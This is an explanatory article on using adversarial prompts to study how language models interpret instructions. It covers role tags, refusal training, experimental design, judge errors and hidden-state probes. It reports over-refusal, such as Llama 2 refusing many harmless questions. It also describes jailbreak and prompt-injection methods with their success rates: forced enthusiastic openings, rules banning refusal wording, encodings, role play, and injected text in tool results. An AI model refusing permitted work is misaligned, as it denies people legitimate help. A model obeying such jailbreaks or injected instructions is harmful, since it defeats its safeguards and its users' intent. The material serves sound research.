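# Adversarial prompting as a method for studying how language models interpret instructions

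## What adversarial prompts are and how models are trained to refuse

An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make a language model act against its training or against instructions that should take priority. Most writing about these prompts treats them as the security problem they are, but researchers also use them to study how models interpret instructions. When a model refuses a request but answers a slightly altered version, the change is evidence of which feature of the text the refusal depended on. Interpreting such a result requires some knowledge of what text the model receives and how its developers trained it to refuse.

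### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A chat model only continues a single sequence of tokens, although a chat product looks like an exchange of separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, explains how the messages become that sequence. A template joins them and inserts special tokens, called role tags, that mark where each message begins and whether it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model. Role tags differ from model to model, even between two chat models built on the same base.

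OpenAI's documented format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If a user types "What is 2 + 2?", the stream contains a marker that opens the message, the word "user", a marker that opens the content, the question and a closing marker. The input ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from there, writing its reasoning and then the answer. If the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, the surrounding software adds the result to the same stream under a tool tag and runs the model again.

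Hugging Face warns that without the tag that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A developer can also supply the first words of the answer after this tag, which is called a prefill. The model then continues from those words as if it had produced them.

But a tag is only another token, and the model learned its meaning in training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) summarises what the tags should convey: user text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response; assistant text is the model's own output; tool text is to be used as information, never as instructions to follow. The roles also indicate the instruction hierarchy, the intended order of priority among instructions from different sources. The architecture doesn't enforce any of this. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces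 many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at each position, in proportions that depend on the tokens. A further computation then transforms each vector separately. Attention is therefore the only way a role tag can influence how the model processes a later word. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record hidden states, read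 properties from them with probes, or change them by steering and activation patching. The next section explains these methods.

### Training to comply and training to refuse

Training starts with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions, which instruction tuning adds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for this training. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers, collected human comparisons of its outputs, and used those preferences as a reward signal for reinforcement learning. The tuned models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably.

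Safety training uses much the same methods on different examples. Developers include requests that the model should not fulfil and reward refusals. The result is a trained safeguard, a tendency to refuse that is encoded in the model's weights. After certain requests, the words that open a refusal become likely, but the safeguard contains no list of forbidden topics that anyone could inspect.

The two kinds of training can pull against each other. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, locate part of the conflict in the quantity that the InstructGPT method maximises. In simplified form it is

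R − β·D + γ·L

where R is the reward for an answer, D measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the model before reinforcement learning, L is the log-probability the model assigns to ordinary pretraining text, and β and γ are weights that the developer sets. Only R can favour a refusal. The other two terms hold the model close to what it was before, and R itself also rewards compliance with harmless instructions. A refusal has to win against all of that. Pushing harder in its favour has a price too: over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Wei and colleagues saw an instance in Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of 2023, which turned down even a harmless control request when a role-play prompt surrounded it.

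### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and filters

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly. In Wei and colleagues' formal definition, an attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model's training discourages, then submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic response to P. In their running example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but Claude answered when the researchers put the same question into a standard text encoding.

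Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text in a less trusted part of its input as if a trusted party had written it. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by the developer who popularised the term, gives the example of an app whose developer instructs a model to translate whatever the user enters into French. The user enters a request to rewrite a sentence in the manner of an eighteenth-century pirate, and the app talks like a pirate. This is not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids talking like a pirate. Prompt injection can also happen without an attacker. Another developer built a chatbot that searched the documentation of Willison's software, and asked it about the meaning of life. The search returned release notes containing a sample command for making a model pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as one.

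The categories overlap, and writers define them differently. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted and untrusted text. NIST classifies attacks by who the attacker is. In its scheme, a jailbreak is one kind of "direct prompting attack", which comes from the system's main user, while "indirect prompt injection" arrives in documents or web pages. A user message that imitates a system prompt to obtain a forbidden answer is both a jailbreak and an injection, and Ye and colleagues treat it as both.

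Defences need a similar distinction, between trained safeguards and external filters. GPT-4 declining the stop-sign question is a trained safeguard, while a separate program that blocks the question before GPT-4 receives it is an external filter. Kumari's November 2026 article *Explained* describes two current designs. Anthropic's classifiers examine both prompts and responses, and the company reported that they cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt the response. This second design is less clearly external because it uses those signals, but the blocking still happens outside the model's weights.

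A refusal produced by a filter gives no evidence about how the model itself interpreted the prompt. Experimenters without access to a commercial product's internals can find it hard to tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model.

### Early tests of whether prompts work by their meaning

Researchers experimented with odd prompts before jailbreaks appeared. In 2021, many researchers assumed that prompts help a model in the way that task instructions help a person. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* by using deliberately wrong instructions.

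The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers wrote more than 30 templates in several categories. Instructive templates described the task correctly. Misleading ones described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones included an unrelated remark, such as a sentence about boiling bonito flakes, and null templates added no words. The models ranged from 235 million to 175 billion parameters, and in most comparisons they had 4 to 256 worked examples to learn from.

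Models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates slowed only some models. Without worked examples in the prompt, T0++, a model tuned on a large collection of written instructions, scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. Every sentence in the test was grammatical, so a model that did as asked would have said "yes" each time and scored 52.7%.

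Webson and Pavlick argue that the models did not simply ignore the prompts, because null templates, which add no words, did far worse than the rest. The choice of answer words mattered even more than the template. With one instructive template, swapping the roles of "yes" and "no" lowered one model's median accuracy by 22 percentage points after 32 examples. The models may still have been able to use the instruction but relied on surface cues in the examples because that was easier. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model failed to understand an instruction or failed to act on it, and the same problem affects nearly every experiment on refusal.

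These models are far weaker than current ones, and T0++ did distinguish between the categories on average, so the numbers are of historical interest. Researchers still use the design, which keeps the task fixed, varies the meaning of the prompt, and compares the model's behaviour with what a reader who understood the prompt would do.

### Two explanations of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks succeed for two reasons. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly into conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a prompt falls within the range of inputs the model can handle but outside the narrower range that safety training covered.

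They tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. They labelled every output by hand. For several methods, they also tested a control that changed only the part thought to make the method work. The table shows the share of requests that received an on-topic answer.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
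|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Answer must open with an enthusiastic phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Control: answer must open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer encoded | 6% | 3% |

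The first two manipulations illustrate competing objectives. The instruction about the opening phrase looks harmless, so instruction tuning favours obeying it, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic beginning. With 32 requests, however, 22% against 6% is seven answers against two, and neither version worked on Claude, so the comparison there is uninformative. The rules about wording provide stronger evidence, with eight answers against none on GPT-4 and five against none on Claude.

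Encoding illustrates mismatched generalisation because large models learn common encodings in pretraining, while safety training probably contains few encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable than the more capable model. It answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its outputs were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. In the table, however, encoding the request alone had little effect, and the large effect appeared only when the answer was encoded too. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the beginning of the answer guides refusal, which the enthusiastic opening also exploits. Encoding may therefore work partly through the other mechanism, even though it is their cleanest example of mismatched generalisation.

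The explanations make different predictions. If objectives compete, a jailbreak can work even when the harmful request is stated openly. Its success should depend on instructions or opening words that make refusing conflict with the model's other objectives, and removing them should bring the refusal back. Larger models should remain vulnerable as long as developers train them towards the same mix of objectives.

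If safety training generalises too narrowly, an adversarial prompt should be more likely to work the less it resembles the training examples, provided the model can still understand it. New abilities should create new gaps in what the training covers, and training against one family of prompts should leave other families working. The 2023 results fit this last prediction. A role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against role play, but at least one other method worked on Claude for each of the 32 requests.

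It can be hard to attribute a given jailbreak to either competing objectives or mismatched generalisation alone. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these two explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are insufficiently understood. It classifies harmful requests disguised as educational questions under competing objectives, though they might equally succeed because safety training included few requests in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually. Combining techniques does take the prompt further from the training examples, but it can also add to the pressure to comply, so the result does not clearly favour one explanation.

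Examining a model's hidden states is a more direct test. If objectives compete, a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful while it answers. If safety training did not cover that kind of input, the representation of harm should be weak or missing. Wei and colleagues could not run this test because OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the weights of the models they studied.

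## How a jailbreak is turned into a controlled experiment

A successful jailbreak shows that a model answered a particular prompt, but not which property of the prompt caused it to answer. Suppose someone puts a forbidden request inside a long scene for a play. The prompt is now longer, its vocabulary and tone have changed, it seems to be about theatre, and the request no longer comes first. Any of these changes could have prevented the refusal. The model might also have answered the plain request if asked again, or the answer might be useless.

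*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) treats every prompt as a combination of a goal (what the user wants done) and a framing (how the user presents it). Experiments on refusal mostly try to vary one and hold the other fixed. A change in refusals is then evidence about the effect of framing if only the framing changed, or about how the model responds to harm if only the goal changed. The separation is never perfect. For example, turning a request for instructions into a request for a scene in a play also changes the goal slightly, because a scene calls for less technical detail.

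### Matched prompts and factorial designs

Matched prompts differ only in the feature under study. Wei and colleagues used such a pair when they compared an enthusiastic opening with the neutral greeting described in the previous section. Both prompts dictated how the answer should open, so the presence of an extra instruction could not explain why the enthusiastic opening did better. To test whether a jailbreak works because of its length, an experimenter can add irrelevant text to the plain request until the two prompts are equally long.

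Many jailbreaks have several parts, and removing them one at a time can mislead, because a part may work only in combination with another. A factorial design tests every combination. Wei and colleagues' encoding results for GPT-4 can be read as a small factorial experiment. GPT-4 answered 3% of requests when nothing was encoded. Encoding only the request added 6 percentage points, and encoding only the answer added 3. If the two effects added up, encoding both would give 12%, but the result was 34%. The other 22 points are an interaction, an effect that appears only when both parts are present. Its size is uncertain, because 34% of 32 requests is only 11 answers.

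The number of versions doubles with each added part. Three parts need eight versions, as in the role-play experiments in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), and ten would need 1,024.

Using the same requests in every condition also makes a comparison more sensitive, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Each request then gives a pair of outcomes when two conditions are compared. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies how refusals change when some of a model's internal sub-networks are switched off, counts the pairs that change from safe to harmful separately from those that change from harmful to safe. Separate counts show changes that the net difference can hide. If twenty requests change in each direction, the attack success rate stays the same.

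### Harmless counterparts and over-refusal

A prompt that reduces refusals of harmful requests may reduce all refusals. To find out, an experimenter needs to test the same prompt on both the harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

For *XSTest* (2023), a test set that researchers still use, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions containing words that often appear in dangerous ones. They then made the smallest edits that turned them into clearly harmful questions, changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", for example. The harmful set has only 200 questions because some serve as the contrast for two harmless ones.

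Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused all 200 harmful questions at least in part, but it also fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that were safe because of their context, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues infer that the model was overly sensitive to particular words and did not process the meaning of the whole question. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% of the harmless questions.

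Over-refusal of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones need separate measurements, because one doesn't predict the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.03). Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still giving unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

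The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless requests the experimenter chooses. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse requests with an openly protective purpose, such as explaining security measures. Its harmless prompts therefore use ambiguous, educational or narrative wording, and models refuse about 18–20% of them, so the rate can rise or fall in response to a manipulation. However, some of these prompts are borderline, and a reasonable person might defend refusing them.

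### Repeated sampling

Chat models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same plain harmful request. He ran 876 requests through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero it changed for 5–12%, which Larsen attributes to small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistent judging.

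For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more above that. He called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs received the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A few topics on which responses vary between runs can therefore account for most of a jailbreak's apparent effect.

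Rewording has a similar effect. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took about 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and a similar number that GPT-4.1 had refused, and reworded each one 25 times. (These count as jailbreaks in this report because the requests came from the user.) Both models refused more than 94% of the reworded prompts, but for 28% of the original prompts with GPT-4o and 32% with GPT-4.1, at least one rewording got at least a partial answer. What the prompt asked for mattered more than the style of rewording. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24% of the variants asking for the text of a ransomware note, but refused all of those asking for malware code.

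These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Some of Heverin's variants asked for a more general or abstract description, which is a milder request, and an unchanged prompt might also have received an answer at least once in 25 runs. Rerunning the original condition controls for the second problem by showing how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. *SafeStart* did this four times for each of seven models and three framings. The net change in attack success rate never exceeded 2.75 percentage points, which gives a standard for judging whether a difference between conditions is real.

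### How scoring can create or hide an effect

An attack success rate depends on a rule for deciding what counts as success. The simplest rule counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", and as compliance otherwise. Röttger and colleagues compared this rule with their own hand labels. It counted GPT-4's advice on a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and it missed refusals in unfamiliar wording. Their hand labels showed that a Mistral model with a safety-oriented system prompt fully or partly refused 96.5% of the harmful questions, but the phrase search found only 67%.

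Counting everything other than clear compliance as a refusal can overstate how often a model refuses. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) describes a model that refused 5 of 100 harmless prompts and reached its length limit on another 21. Counting both groups as refusals would have given an over-refusal rate of 26% instead of 5%.

Most recent studies use another language model to judge the answers. These judges can recognise an unusual refusal, but they also make errors. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 responses and instructions. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, although it agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of them. Agreement was high because most of the responses were refusals, which are easy to recognise.

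The smaller judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive, especially when the answer was fiction. Among the first 900 responses, the reference judge found 26 compliant answers to prompts with a fictional frame. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of the 26 as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, labelled all 26 that way. Such uneven errors are worse for an experiment than a judge that is too strict throughout, because the conditions are still ranked correctly when the judge misses the same share of successes in each. If a judge misses successes mainly in stories, fictional framing will appear to protect the model even when it makes the model more likely to comply.

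*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports errors in the other direction. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses to five kinds of attack and found that four specialised judges performed close to chance. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful ranked last after they multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its apparent successes that people confirmed. But people labelled only responses that an earlier judge had marked as harmful, so the sample leaves out obvious refusals, on which judges do well, and any harmful answers that the earlier judge missed. The study is therefore good evidence that judges count some failed attacks as successes, but it does not measure how accurate judges are on all responses.

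False successes accumulate when an experimenter tries many variants and counts a prompt as broken if any of them appears to work. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) generated 30,000 responses to each of 400 prompts. On the 20 hardest prompts, nearly all the apparent jailbreaks were errors by the judge, which wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses. If such errors were independent, 100 attempts at one of these prompts would produce at least one false success about 76% of the time.

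People usually check a judge's labels, and they need to do so without knowing which condition each response came from. For *SafeStart*, two annotators labelled 587 responses this way. For two of the models, the sample included every prompt where the judge's label changed between conditions in one of the tests. Any reported difference between conditions depends on these prompts.

### Empty answers and lost ability

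A model can avoid refusing and still give no help. Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result, and the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a graded score instead:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

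Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, and the formula rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

To test the score, the researchers collected human ratings of 1,361 responses to prompts using 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, while their score overestimated it by 0.01. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank the methods in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). The researchers then applied 37 methods to 313 forbidden questions and three models. Most methods scored low, but a few were highly effective. An attacker who could pick the best method for each question would have scored at least 0.95 on every model.

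Some of the empty answers came from jailbreaks that had made the model less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which the model would answer even without a jailbreak. They gave the jailbroken questions to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, and they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, jailbreaks that were better at preventing refusals tended to lower answer quality. The first version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reported that some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's score on such an exam from 78% to 35%.

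More capable models lose much less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested five of the company's models by applying 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had worked against Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

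Averaged over the jailbreaks and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Part of the difference arose because the larger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Accuracy fell more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests biological knowledge. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

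These results come from one family of models and from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. Still, the results weaken an argument developers might make, that a jailbroken model is too confused to be dangerous.

A graded score such as StrongREJECT's combines willingness and ability, so a low score from a weak model may mean only that it could not read the prompt. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions the model gave would not have worked. That rule suits a study of how a model interprets a request, while the StrongREJECT score is better for estimating how much an attacker gains. Researchers can estimate how much of a low score comes from lost ability by putting the same jailbreak around harmless questions, as both studies of ability did.

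### Separating readiness to refuse from telling harm apart

Researchers can use refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to test whether a manipulation changed how well the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request or only how readily the model refuses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, provides a measure of each.

The theory imagines that each request produces some value of apparent harmfulness. The values for harmless requests form a bell curve, and those for harmful requests form another of the same width, further to the right. The model refuses when the value passes a threshold. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then

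d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The model leans towards refusing when c is negative and towards answering when c is positive.

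The table gives four invented cases.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Stricter system prompt | 97% | 22% | 2.65 | −0.55 |
| Jailbreak A | 62% | 1% | 2.63 | 1.01 |
| Jailbreak B | 62% | 10% | 1.59 | 0.49 |

The stricter system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, but not much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. H rises by seven points, which alone would suggest better safety, but d′ hardly changes.

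Both jailbreaks lower H to 62%, so a study of harmful requests alone could not distinguish them. Jailbreak A makes the model less ready to refuse anything. Jailbreak B doesn't change how often the model refuses harmless requests, but makes harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones, as one would expect if it disguised the harm. The evidence is that F is 1% under jailbreak A and 10% under jailbreak B. Harmless prompts that the model never refuses could not reveal this difference, which is a good reason to use ambiguous ones.

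In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to ordinary system prompts. They wrote eight families of prompt, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, isolating untrusted sources, offering safe alternatives, and treating supplied text as material to transform. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one said when to apply it, and the third kind also said what to do in other or unclear cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 system prompts.

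Thirteen models received the prompts. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under every prompt, 600 harmful and 250 harmless, taken from XSTest and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers report the effects as partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. For c, it was 0.286 for the prompt's family and 0.188 for its clarity. For d′, it was 0.080 for family and 0.014 for clarity, and the effect of clarity was not statistically significant.

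The average c rose from 0.302 with prompts that put refusing first to 0.553 with prompts that put answering first, and c rose in all 13 models. It fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while d′ stayed at about 2.4.

The apparent effect of clarity may come from other differences between the prompts, since the most detailed ones are also longer and several of them mention refusing where the vague versions do not. In the family of prompts that puts answering first, for instance, the vague prompts only ask the model to be helpful, while a detailed version also tells it to refuse clearly harmful requests. Adding the same sentence about refusal to the vague prompts would test whether mentioning refusal explains the effect.

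There is much less evidence on the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because of the cost, the signal detection analysis used only 28–30 XSTest requests for each. When Gupta and Tanwisuth limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the family of the prompt again affected c (0.215) much more than d′ (0.060). But only eight of the 28 requests were harmful, so a single request accounts for 12.5 percentage points of H. Gemini's higher d′ (4.08, against 2.88 for Opus) is therefore weak evidence that it separates harmful requests from harmless ones better than Opus does.

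Scoring is another weakness. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, the model that labeled none of 900 responses as compliant in one of Bin Safi's tests, though with different instructions and categories. Here it agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses. It matched 18 of the 21 the rater called refusals, the label the analysis depends on, but only 5 of the 27 the rater called safe help. The analysis also counts clarifying questions and safe alternatives as failures to refuse, so a model that answered every harmful request with a safe alternative would have a very low H. The difference between the effects on c and on d′ is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but the exact values of c are weak evidence of how cautious these models are.

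### Probes, steering and activation patching

Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that d′ measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, not whether the model recognises harm. A model that recognised harm perfectly but answered every request would have a d′ of zero. Researchers examine hidden states to distinguish recognition from refusal.

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a hidden state. The experimenter runs many harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records the hidden state h at a chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt. A simple classifier then learns weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. The weights define a direction. A simpler method uses the average hidden state of the harmful prompts minus that of the harmless ones as the direction.

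If the probe works on new prompts, the hidden state contains information that correlates with the label. This doesn't prove that later layers use the information, or that it is about harm. If every harmful prompt in the training set mentions weapons, the probe may have learned to detect weapons. Good controls therefore include topics that were absent from training, pairs with shared vocabulary such as those in XSTest, and a comparison with a classifier given only the words. For jailbreaks, the experimenter must also put harmless requests into the same wrapper, such as role play, to check whether the probe is detecting the wrapper instead of harm. If the probe fails on a jailbreak, the jailbreak may have removed the information or only moved it to a direction the probe doesn't use.

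Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Let v be a direction of length 1. The experimenter can add it to a hidden state,

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, or remove whatever part of the hidden state lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If adding the direction v makes the model refuse harmless requests, v is enough to produce refusals. If removing v stops refusals of harmful requests, those refusals depended on v. Neither result proves that a particular jailbreak works through v. To prove that, researchers would have to show that the jailbreak reduces h·v and that restoring h·v brings the refusal back.

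Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disrupt it, and a disrupted model may stop refusing. The usual control adds or removes random directions with the same strength. This control is fairly weak because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has little to do with anything the model represents. A direction taken from an unrelated contrast, such as questions about cooking and questions about sport, is a stronger control. The experimenter should also check that the steered model still writes fluently and does other tasks well. Testing harmless requests shows how specific the effect is. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* uses the 250 harmless XSTest questions this way to test whether editing out a single direction removes over-refusal along with the refusal of harmful requests.

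Activation patching tests where in the model the difference between two runs lies. Take a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. The experimenter records the hidden states from the refused run, then starts the jailbroken run and replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with its counterpart. The model computes everything after that point as usual. A common measure of the result is

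effect = (patched − jailbroken) / (refused − jailbroken)

where each term is a score for how strongly the model favours a refusal in that run. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it restored the refusal completely.

If patching a hidden state from the refused run into the jailbroken run has a large effect, this shows that the state carries enough of the difference between the runs to change the outcome. It doesn't show what the information is about. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may also reach the answer by other routes. Patching from the jailbroken run into the refused one tests whether the refusal depended on the hidden state at that place.

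As a control, the experimenter should repeat the patch with hidden states from a harmless request. If that also restores the refusal, the disturbance caused it, not information about harm. A patch from a different harmful request tests whether the effect comes from harmfulness in general or from the details of one request. The two prompts also need to line up token by token, or the patch will put the state for one word in the place of another. Jailbreaks are usually much longer than the plain request, so experimenters often patch the role tags just before the answer, which are the same in both runs.

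## How models work out who is speaking

Whether a model should follow an instruction depends partly on where the instruction came from. A request to upload a file is routine from the user but suspicious from a web page. The role tag is the secure way to identify the source, because the surrounding software inserts it and an outsider normally cannot. But text from different sources also differs in style. Users ask for things, tools return data, and some models write their private reasoning in a distinctive, clipped style. In training, the tag and the style nearly always indicate the same source, so a model could learn to identify the source from either.

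Ye and colleagues argue that models identify who is speaking mainly by the style of the text. They call the resulting failure role confusion, in which a model gives text from an untrusted source the authority of the trusted role it imitates. A model that obeys instructions in a web page may have mistaken them for the user's, or may have identified their source correctly and obeyed anyway. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Ye and colleagues looked for the role in the model's hidden states.

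### Probes that can learn only the tag

To train their probes, Ye and colleagues took about 250 passages of non-conversational web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags for each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The copies of a passage differed only in the tag. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could not separate tag from style, because nearly everything inside user tags also reads like a user.

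The researchers then trained a classifier at each layer to predict the role from the hidden states of the words between the tags. They excluded the tags themselves so that the classifier could use only the tag's effect on the words after it. Position could still have revealed the role, because in many models the final answer follows a block of reasoning and so appears later in the sequence, so they put random filler in that block and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

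For a token with hidden state h, the probe gives a probability P(role | h) for every role. The researchers call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", from chain of thought, the usual term for reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They call the probability of the user role "Userness". They accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, a kind of text it had never seen in training.

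### One conversation under three sets of tags

The main demonstration uses a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows each kind of text's average score for its original role at a middle layer.

| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
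|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's answers | Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

A probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have detected nothing in text without them. The untagged reasoning still scored 83%, so its style must change the hidden states in much the same way as a real reasoning tag does. Putting the reasoning inside user tags did not undo this change, and its user score was just 2%.

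The result holds beyond one conversation. Ye and colleagues put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, which is where an agent would see a command from a web page. In four open-weight models, the average user score was still between 76% and 88%, compared with 84% to nearly 100% under the correct tags. The tool score stayed below 20%.

Position was the main cue for the system role. When the researchers inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation with no other tags, its system score was about 5%, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b. In that model, the system and user scores also partly predicted when it would follow a user's instruction over a conflicting one from the system.

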